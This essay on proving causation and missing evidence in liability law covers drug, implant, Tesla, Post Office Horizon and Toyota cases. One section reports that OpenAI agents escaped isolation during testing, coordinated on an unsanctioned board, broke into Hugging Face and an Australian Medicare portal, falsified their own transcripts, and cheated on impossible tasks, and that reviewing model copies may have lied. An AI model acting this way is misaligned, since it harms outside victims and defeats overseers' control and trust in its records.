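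By the time *Daubert* reached the Supreme Court in 1993, researchers had published more than 30 studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin caused malformations. Merrell Dow had stopped selling the drug ten years earlier because of the cost of the lawsuits. Appeals corrected most of the wrong verdicts, but too late to keep Bendectin on the market. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a pill with the same two active ingredients for the same purpose.

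Juries in the silicone breast implant cases had less scientific evidence to consider. Women claimed that silicone leaking from the implants had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. In 1991 a San Francisco jury awarded one of them $7.3 million, and the next year the FDA restricted the implants because manufacturers had not shown that they were safe. Manufacturers agreed to a $4.25 billion settlement in 1994. A few months later, researchers at the Mayo Clinic published the first large study, which compared 749 women with implants to 1,498 without and found no increase in these diseases. By then, so many women had filed claims that the settlement fund was too small to cover them. Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

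Judge Sam Pointer, who oversaw the federal breast implant lawsuits, appointed a panel of four scientists in 1996: an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. After two years' work, they reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused immune diseases. Their recorded testimony was available for trials across the country, so juries no longer had to rely only on experts hired by the two sides. Claims for immune disease lost most of their value, while claims for ruptures and scarring continued. But months before the panel reported, Dow Corning had agreed to pay $3.2 billion in its bankruptcy.

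The panel could settle the argument because thousands of women had similar implants and because independent researchers had, by then, studied them. It could not have done much in 1991. The manufacturers were partly to blame for this, since they had sold implants for decades with little testing. The legal scholar Margaret Berger proposed in 1997 that companies should be liable for failing to investigate a product's risks, without proof that the product caused the illness. That would encourage research, but it would also make companies pay people whom their products had not harmed. (The panel's answer covered only the diseases it was asked about. In 2011 the FDA reported a possible link between implants and a rare lymphoma.)

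### When the missing evidence is nobody's fault

Courts sometimes relax the but-for test for claimants who cannot satisfy it. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The two were equally likely to have fired it, so the injured man could not show that either one had more likely than not caused his injury, and under the ordinary rule both would have escaped liability. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove the shot was not his, a rule known as alternative liability.

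*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that about 200 companies had sold to prevent miscarriage and that caused cancer in some daughters of the women who took it. The daughters fell ill many years later and usually could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. The California Supreme Court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market, and each maker had to pay in proportion to its own share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. A company with 10 percent of the market would pay $100,000 of a $1 million loss. It might not have made the pills that harmed that particular daughter, but over many such cases its payments should roughly equal the harm it did. Courts have mostly refused to extend this market-share liability to other products, often because different makers' versions of those products were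 not equally dangerous.

English law made a similar exception in *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002). Several employers had exposed the same workers to asbestos, which causes the cancer mesothelioma, and doctors could not say which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords held that, to prove causation, the workers needed to show only that an employer had materially increased their risk. It later limited each employer's payment to its share of the exposure, but within months Parliament made each employer liable for the full loss in mesothelioma cases.

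Causation is also hard to prove when the patient was already likely to die. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer allegedly cut a man's chance of survival from 39 percent to 25 percent. He would probably have died either way, so under the but-for test his doctors would owe his family nothing for the delay. The Supreme Court of Washington allowed the claim. Courts that accept this "loss of chance" theory usually award the full loss multiplied by the chance the doctor took away. Here that would be 14 percent of the full loss, or $140,000 for a $1 million loss. The House of Lords rejected the theory for medical negligence in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), and American courts rarely use it outside medicine.

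Proportional payments give a careless defendant a better incentive than a 50 percent threshold. But none of these rules helps a claimant who can't establish general causation. The judges in *Summers* knew that shotguns can blind people, and the judges in *Fairchild* knew that asbestos causes mesothelioma. If two companies' trading agents were both faulty and either could have triggered a crash, a court could treat the companies like the two hunters, but it would first need to know that such faults can trigger a crash. Market shares would be a poor guide to the companies' responsibility, because two AI models may differ in risk far more than two makers' DES pills.

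### What investigators can test on an AI system

In some respects, it should be easier to prove what an AI system caused than what a drug caused. An investigator with the right access can rerun an AI system from the same starting point and change one thing, but nobody can do that with a patient's treatment. Logs can also be far more detailed than most patients' records.

Suppose a company's purchasing agent pays a fraudulent invoice, and the customer blames the company for leaving out a safety check. An investigator gives the same version of the agent the same invoice 1,000 times without the check and 1,000 times with it. The agent pays 60 times without the check and 20 times with it. The relative risk is 3, so by the earlier formula there is a 67 percent chance that the omission caused the payment. This figure applies to the situation in which the loss occurred, whereas a figure from a drug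 study applies to an average patient. The investigator compares the agent with and without the check, rather than with no agent at all, because the legal question is what proper care would have prevented.

The result is still a probability, because many AI systems behave differently from one run to the next. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) lists this instability among the flaws that distinguish agents built on language models from human ones, and adds that distracting details in the context can change what a model does. An investigator therefore has to reconstruct everything that was in the agent's context, including web pages that may have changed since. Rare failures also take many runs to detect. If the agent pays such an invoice once in a million times, 1,000 runs will almost certainly not reproduce the payment.

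Developers replace models, so the version that caused the harm may no longer be available to rerun. When several agents work together, each responds to the others' output, so a small difference early in a rerun can lead to a completely different sequence of events. If a person read an AI system's advice and then decided what to do, an investigator cannot rerun that decision.

### Suits over chatbots

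In most of the recent lawsuits over chatbots, the alleged harm depended on a person's own decision. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued the chatbot's maker in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. The company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

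Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* draws on his chat logs. Orlins reports in *Objection* that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, and OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

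These logs are better evidence of what happened than almost any malpractice claimant has, but they cannot show what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had ended the conversations or alerted someone. In its answer to the suit, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and blames his "misuse" of it (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The company claims he told the chatbot that he had first had suicidal thoughts at 11, that people he trusted had ignored his pleas for help, and that a medication had made his depression worse. Even if all of this is true, ChatGPT could still have been a but-for cause of his death, since a harm can have several. OpenAI can also invoke the traditional American rule that suicide is an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. Courts make exceptions to this rule, which vary by jurisdiction.

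The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, have tried to rule out other causes in advance. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their account that he had no history of mental illness and had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for homework and hobbies. They allege that after he began asking it about Stoic philosophy in January 2026, it led him towards nihilism over three months and presented suicide in a harmful way. They say that 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and that a police investigation found no family conflict and named the conversations as a contributing factor.

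Doctors who testify about specific causation often reason by elimination too. This method works only if the list of possible causes is nearly complete, and parents and police may not know everything that troubles a teenager. It also assumes general causation, which here means that conversations with a chatbot can lead a previously healthy person to suicide. A simple comparison of users and non-users would not prove this, because people who are already suicidal may confide in chatbots more. A developer could learn more by comparing large groups of users who happened to receive different versions of its safeguards, but outsiders do not have the data.

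General causation is easier to prove in another case. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. Doctors know that stopping such drugs can bring on fatal seizures. The court would mainly have to decide whether she would have reduced the dose anyway, and her messages may help answer that.

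Courts will have many more chances to consider these questions. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private claimants in one week of October 2026. The states may have an easier time, because a state that sues over deceptive business practices usually does not have to prove that the practices injured a particular person.

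### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

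Few claimants could expect the access these investigators had. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, questioned nine of its researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. OpenAI eventually gave them some 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, but they had only about 285 during the first two visits. After they pointed out the gap, they received the rest and significantly revised their report. A claimant's lawyer who did not know that transcripts were missing might not have asked for them.

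The investigators estimated that even the larger set covered only a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The agents had falsified entries in at least 7 percent of the transcripts, although the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious. Nobody could read so much text, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The copies made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. METR could not rule out that the copies had lied.

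The difficulty of proving causation depends on whose conduct the claimant blames. No single agent was clearly a but-for cause, since hundreds of others were doing similar work. One agent set up the main message board, but a different board had been running for five hours, so the agents might have found each other anyway. This matters little when one company runs all the agents, because the claimant can blame the company. If the 700 agents had belonged to 20 companies, a court would have faced something like the asbestos exposures in *Fairchild*.

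A claim about how OpenAI ran the test would be much simpler. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff linked the activity to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They took it offline, made changes and resumed the tests on July 7. If they had waited, the agents that attacked Hugging Face over the following days would not have been running. A judge can follow this causal argument without understanding anything the agents did. Whether it was careless to resume is a separate question, and hindsight could bias the answer, though Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs.

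Proving that OpenAI had trained the model badly would be far harder. Its report describes the main model as trained for persistence and for working with other agents. METR found that the agents looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. Either the training or the tasks could have contributed to the attack. Separating the two would require running the model again on tasks it could complete and comparing it with a version trained differently. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so METR could not query it, and the agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation, which would try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

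OpenAI did not at first know that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, which had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies made the connection by comparing their findings.

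Nobody made such a connection when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website a month earlier. The agent, which was assigned to research medical spending, accessed non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal on June 19, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on September 10. The government had not noticed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

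*OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that OpenAI discovered the access while reviewing earlier activity because of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records. If Hugging Face had not caught the agents in July, Australia might never have learned it had anything to sue over.

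## When the defendant controls the evidence

An injured person often cannot say what went wrong because the defendant has the records, the equipment and the witnesses. A court can order the defendant to disclose this evidence. If that produces nothing, the court may presume the missing fact, and its choice of presumption can decide the case.

### Byrne v. Boadle

In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a window above a dealer's shop in Liverpool and hit a man walking past. Neither eyewitness could say why it fell, so the trial judge dismissed the claim for lack of evidence. On appeal, the defence argued that the dealer's servants might have been lowering the barrel with the utmost care.

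The Court of Exchequer ruled for Byrne. According to the English Reports' *Byrne v. Boadle*, Chief Baron Pollock thought that a barrel could not roll out of a warehouse without some negligence, and that it was "preposterous" to make the victim find witnesses from inside the building. Baron Bramwell pointed out that Byrne had no way of knowing what had happened, while the dealer knew and had chosen not to tell the jury.

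Pollock described such cases with the Latin phrase res ipsa loquitur, "the thing speaks for itself". *The Law of Falling Objects* (2007) notes that nearly all commentators trace the phrase's use in negligence law to this case. American courts traditionally set three conditions for applying the rule. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily does not happen without negligence, the defendant must have had exclusive control of whatever caused it, and the claimant must not have contributed to it.

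Courts have never fully agreed on what follows. In most American states, the jury may infer negligence from the accident but does not have to, and the claimant keeps the burden of proof. California goes a little further and requires the defendant to produce some evidence in reply. A few courts have put the whole burden on the defendant, who then loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports that in November 2026 a Florida appeals court ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist whose passenger was injured when his bike tipped over, because the judge had wrongly told jurors that they could infer negligence unless the motorcyclist proved otherwise.

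### How much an accident proves

The first condition is really a claim about probability, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows when it holds. Let c be the share of operations that surgeons perform carelessly, a the chance of a certain accident in a careless operation, and b its chance in a careful one. The probability that a surgeon was careless, given the accident, is

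(c × a) / (c × a + (1 − c) × b).

Suppose 10 percent of operations are careless, and the accident follows 1 in 100 of those but only 1 in 10,000 careful ones. Out of 100,000 operations, 10,000 are careless and lead to 100 accidents. The 90,000 careful operations lead to 9. So 100 of the 109 accidents, or about 92 percent, result from careless operations, and a court can safely infer negligence. But if the accident follows 1 in 500 careful operations, they lead to 180 accidents, and the probability of carelessness falls to about 36 percent.

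An accident can be extremely rare and still be no evidence of carelessness. If one patient in 100,000 has a fatal reaction to an anaesthetic however careful the doctor is, a death does not change the 10 percent probability that the doctor was careless. The probability also depends on how common carelessness is. If only 1 percent of surgeons' operations were careless, the figure of 92 percent in the first example would drop to about 50 percent.

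Bramwell's remark about the silent dealer suggests a second piece of evidence, the defendant's silence. In the example with the 36 percent result, 100 of the 280 accidents involved careless surgeons. Suppose careful surgeons can explain the accident 80 percent of the time, but careless ones offer an innocent explanation only 30 percent of the time. Then 70 careless surgeons and 36 careful ones say nothing. The probability that a silent surgeon was careless is therefore 66 percent, which is enough for the patient to win.

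### Ybarra v. Spangard

Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed at a California hospital in 1939 and woke with pain near his right shoulder. The muscles around the shoulder later wasted away. He sued the doctors and nurses who had looked after him, but because he had been unconscious, he could not say which of them had hurt him or how. The trial judge dismissed the case.

In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), nobody had exclusive control of the patient throughout, so the traditional rule did not fit. Chief Justice Gibson applied it anyway, because the patient would otherwise depend on the staff's willingness to identify the person at fault. In *Dierman v. Providence Hospital*, Justice Traynor described the result as a burden on everyone in attendance to give an "initial explanation" of the accident and their conduct. The court later said in *Summers v. Tice*, the case of the two hunters, that *Ybarra*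 had not strictly been about the burden of proof, but it read the decision as letting a patient hold anyone connected with the operation liable without showing who did what. *Oldis v. La Societe Francaise De Bienfaisance Mutuelle* quotes that passage.

The rule gives a nurse who saw the surgeon make a mistake a reason to say so, because she may have to pay damages if she keeps quiet. But at Ybarra's retrial, the doctors and nurses who testified all said they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge, sitting without a jury, found against every defendant, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949). Ybarra was compensated, but the court still did not know what had happened to him. If one person's mistake caused the injury, most of the staff held liable had done nothing wrong.

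Shifting the burden to the defendants can produce an explanation only if somebody has one. The judges in *Ybarra* could at least be fairly sure that a properly performed appendix operation does not cause a healthy shoulder to waste away.

### Lost and destroyed evidence

Courts have long penalised people who withhold evidence. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. The judge told the jury to assume that the missing stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

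American federal courts are now more forgiving about electronic records. *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC et al* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, sets out how Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure works. A party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve data for a lawsuit may have to make up for the harm this does to the other side. But the judge may presume that the lost data was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it, only if it acted with intent to deprive the other side of the data. The duty to preserve data normally begins when a party should expect a lawsuit, so a company that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days breaks no rule if nobody complains before then.

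Requiring proof of intent protects companies that lose data by accident, but it can also make withholding evidence profitable. Suppose that withholding a file would cut a claimant's chance of winning $50 million from 60 to 20 percent. This would reduce the defendant's expected damages by $20 million. If the court cannot establish intent and orders the defendant only to repay the $500,000 the claimant spent looking for the file, the defendant still gains far more than it loses. Deterring this would require a much larger penalty, which would also fall on honest companies with badly organised servers.

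### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for his phone, ran through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

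*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes the plaintiffs' search for a snapshot, a package of data from which Tesla can make a video of what a car's cameras detected before a crash. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot, and a year later it told the court that it had no further data. In August 2024, the plaintiffs got the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

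Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that a hacker who had taken Tesla computers apart for years found the key data that Tesla had said it didn't have. He needed only minutes once he had a copy of the car's data, which the car had marked for deletion. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on the central database. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything.

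The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule for them without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She found too little evidence that Tesla had acted intentionally, and ordered it only to repay the cost of recovering the data.

The data did not settle the case either. In the reconstructed video, the car detects the SUV from about 170 feet away, roughly two seconds before impact, and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, roughly one second before impact. The plaintiffs argued that the car detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. Tesla replied that an attentive driver would have had time to react. Jurors could at least watch the video and follow both arguments without knowing how the software worked.

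In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified only about the data. By Tesla's account, Judge Bloom ruled that the handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but only after the jury had heard all the evidence about it. Tesla also said she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that this handling showed Tesla knew Autopilot was defective. Tesla quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told the press that she thought jurors had awarded the punitive damages because of a cover-up.

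If she is right, the jury imposed a far heavier penalty than the judge was willing to impose. That should make other companies search their servers more thoroughly. But much of the $243 million verdict may then punish Tesla for something the judge did not find it had done on purpose, rather than for how it designed its cars.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to reverse the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. In November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

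Another Florida judge did find that Tesla had deliberately disregarded orders, in a separate lawsuit over a fatal crash. The court had ordered Tesla in 2023 to produce documents about its vehicle testing. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Tesla handed over 123,000 pages in July 2025. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that the judge considered their format "virtually useless to the plaintiffs". A defendant can keep evidence from plaintiffs by producing too many documents in an unusable form, as well as by deleting it.

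The plaintiffs in *Benavides* were also lucky that the police had kept the computers for five years and that nothing had overwritten the data. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not recover the data from a similar crash today.

### The EU's presumptions

European courts have traditionally given claimants much less access to a defendant's documents than American courts have. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, changes this for claims about defective products, and its definition of a product now includes software. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable if its product was not as safe as people are entitled to expect, even if it took proper care.

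A claimant who makes a plausible case can have the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as long as the request is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help a claimant who received 123,000 useless pages.

If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive does not mention intent, so a company in Tesla's position could face this presumption for an honest failure to find its own data. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes it caused the damage if such defects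 typically cause that kind of damage.

A further presumption applies if, even after disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both. The claimant then needs to show only that these are likely. This could make a large difference in Germany, where a judge must ordinarily be convinced that a fact is true. Its effect is less clear in a country such as Ireland, where claimants already win if their case is more likely true than not.

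The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. Member states may abolish this defence for certain products.

The directive protects only individuals, and only against death, injury (including psychological injury), and damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. It does not cover a company whose AI agent pays a fraudulent invoice, or a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2022) describes a companion law proposed by the European Commission, the AI Liability Directive, which would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for claims that someone's fault led an AI system to cause harm. The Commission announced in February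 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Such claims remain subject to each country's own law.

### The Post Office and the reliable computer

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, anyone who relied on computer records in a criminal trial had to prove that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, the official law reform body, which thought it impractical.

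At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. The sub-postmasters who ran them began to see shortfalls in their accounts that they could not explain. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office brought its own prosecutions and used Horizon's figures to help convict about 700 people of theft, false accounting or fraud. One of them, Seema Misra, was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data, and the court had refused to stop the trial over the data that was missing.

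Bayes' theorem shows how much damage such a presumption can do. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sub-postmasters steal, and that their accounts all show a shortfall. If the software never makes mistakes, everyone with a shortfall is a thief. If it creates a false shortfall in just 1 percent of the other 9,900 branches, it puts 99 innocent people under suspicion, and only about half of the sub-postmasters with shortfalls are thieves.

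A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of Horizon's faults. That evidence came out only after some 550 sub-postmasters sued together. In 2019 the High Court, which had seen Fujitsu's log of known errors, found that bugs had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. The presumption contributed to these convictions, but so did the Post Office's failure to disclose evidence that prosecutors must disclose whatever the rule about computers.

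In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. It suggested exempting routine material, such as text messages and breath-test readings, from any new rule, so that prosecutors would not have to prove that every phone worked. The barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computer scientists and lawyers have proposed that anyone relying on a computer system should first disclose its known errors and the record of changes to it. A court could check whether a party had disclosed these without having to understand the software itself.

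### When the developer cannot explain either

A presumption helps only those who suspect that something went wrong. A barrel in the street is obviously the result of an accident, but when an AI agent loses money on a trade, the loss may look like ordinary bad luck.

Even after an obvious failure, the court would need to know how often such failures happen when developers have been careful and when they have not. Nobody has this information for a new system. Passing 1,000 tests would not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 500, because a system with that rate has about a 14 percent chance of passing them all. In the surgical example, changing the rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10,000 raised the probability of carelessness from 36 to 92 percent. A developer can run many more tests, but it may have to start again with the next version.

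A defendant's silence also stops being evidence of carelessness if careful developers can explain a model's decisions no better than careless ones. In the surgeon example, silence raised the probability from 36 to 66 percent because careful surgeons could usually explain what had happened. If careful and careless developers are silent equally often, the probability stays at 36 percent.

If a court shifts the burden of proof to developers, it will find against careful and careless ones alike, because neither can show what went wrong inside the model. Developers will then pay for nearly all the harm their systems visibly cause, which is close to strict liability. There may be good reasons for strict liability, but a legislature that wants it could adopt it openly, and then the parties wouldn't have to argue about whether the developer took care.

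Courts could instead let developers rebut the presumption by proving which tests they ran, who monitored the system and how they responded to warnings. Judges can check such facts, much as they check whether a board discussed food safety. But a developer that knows which documents a court will want can produce them and still leave out the test that mattered. Under the EU directive, proof of a careful process is not enough, because the manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was careful.

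Much will therefore depend on how courts apply the defence for undiscoverable defects. A developer could argue that no existing method would have revealed the flaw in its model, and the claimant could reply that the right prompt would have revealed it in seconds. If courts accept the developer's argument too readily, the companies that understand their systems least will have the best defence. But almost any flaw looks discoverable once someone knows where to look, so a court influenced by hindsight could make the defence almost useless.

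All these rules also assume that the defendant controls the evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their own records. If an agent deleted its logs without instruction, an American judge would have to decide whether the company had intended to deprive the claimant of them. In Europe, the directive requires disclosure only of evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which may not include deleted logs. Requiring developers to keep logs where their agents cannot alter them would help, and a court can find out whether a company has done so.

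## How courts handled software blamed for harm in the Toyota cases

Ordinary software, unlike a trained AI model, consists of instructions that a person can read. In the lawsuits over Toyota cars that allegedly sped up on their own, the plaintiffs' experts spent about 18 months reading the cars' software. An Oklahoma jury then decided whether the software had caused a fatal crash. NASA engineers had already searched the same software for the government and found no fault that would explain the complaints.

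The software controlled the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. In older cars, a cable connects the throttle to the accelerator pedal. Toyota replaced the cable with electronics in the Camry starting with the 2002 model year. Sensors measure how far the driver has pressed the pedal, a computer calculates how far the throttle should open, and a small motor opens it.

### Four explanations for a runaway car

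A loose floor mat can trap the accelerator pedal after the driver has pressed it all the way down. A trapped pedal led to a fatal crash in August 2009. Some of Toyota's pedals could also stick on their own. Toyota recalled millions of cars for these two problems, and after the publicity hundreds more drivers complained that their cars had accelerated unintentionally.

The third explanation is that the driver pressed the wrong pedal. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, first reached this conclusion in 1986, according to its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015). After an eight-year investigation of some 60 million General Motors cars, it decided that many of the drivers had pressed the accelerator while believing they were braking. Nine in ten of the crashed cars had no cruise control, the only electronic device that could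 have opened the throttle.

A driver who presses the wrong pedal will sincerely report that the brakes failed. In 2012 a committee of the National Academies' National Research Council found NHTSA's reasoning about such reports valid. NHTSA had found no way for the throttle system to disable the brakes, and working brakes can hold back a car that starts from a standstill. If the car leaps forward and a mechanic later finds the brakes in good order, the driver most likely pressed the wrong pedal. The argument is weaker at highway speed, because a driver who pumps the brakes while the throttle is wide open loses the power assistance and has to push much harder.

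The last explanation was a fault in the electronics. It was the hardest to test, because some software faults leave no trace.

### What NASA looked for

NHTSA lacked the expertise to settle the question, so it asked NASA for help in March 2010. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) describes unusually good access. The team had the design drawings, the source code and six cars bought from owners who had complained, and it met with Toyota's engineers. Its software specialists worked at Toyota's premises in California from mid-April to mid-August 2010, with an interpreter and a program that roughly translated the Japanese documents. They focused on the 2005 four-cylinder Camry, whose engine software ran to more than 280,000 lines.

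NASA's engineers used programs that search code for common mistakes, such as reading a value before it is set. They also built models of the throttle control and checked the models' predictions on real cars. They identified two ways in which the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle wide without recording an error.

One possible cause required two electrical faults that together imitated a pressed pedal. The team found that a "tin whisker", a hair-like metal crystal, had caused the first fault in a pedal from one of the complaints. But the two faults should occur together much less often than one occurs alone. If the pair were causing accidents, many more cars should have come in for repair with a single fault and an error code, and the warranty records showed no such pattern.

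The other possibility was a software malfunction that opened the throttle while the rest of the engine control kept working normally. The team found no path through the code that would cause this. It could not use the warranty argument here, because drivers would not take a car in for repair if the malfunction disappeared when the engine restarted. The 35 million miles of testing that Toyota reported were not much help either, because drivers reported unintended acceleration only about once in 1.4 billion miles. At that rate, the tests had roughly a one-in-forty chance of producing a single case.

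The best evidence against an electronic cause was that complaints rose with publicity but did not rise consistently when Toyota introduced electronic throttles. This makes it unlikely that electronics caused most of the incidents, but it doesn't rule out a rare fault. A defect behind 20 of the 831 Camry complaints would hardly have shown up in the trend.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but warned that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood left out that warning. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes him saying that "the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause, "Period." The National Research Council thought NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation, but found it "troubling" that the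 regulator could not answer questions about electronics convincingly without NASA. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that had worked for plaintiffs' lawyers, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to check how it and NASA had reached their conclusions.

### What the plaintiffs' experts found

Michael Barr, an engineer who specializes in software built into machines, led the plaintiffs' review. Toyota made the code available in a guarded room in Maryland with no internet connection. Barr's team had about 18 months with the code, compared with NASA's four, and could start from NASA's published findings. A review this large made sense only because hundreds of claims involved similar software, since the family of one crash victim could not have paid for it.

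Barr's main allegation concerned task death, in which an engine computer stops running one of its tasks while the others continue. The tasks take turns on the processor, and a small table in memory records which of them are due to run. If a single bit in that table flips from 1 to 0, task death may result. Electrical interference can flip a bit, and so can a bug that makes one part of the program overwrite another part's memory.

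The task that worried Barr most is known as Task X, because the court kept its real name secret. It calculated the throttle position and ran several of the fail-safes, the routines meant to catch a malfunction. If Task X stopped running, the throttle could stay open with part of the protection against that disabled.

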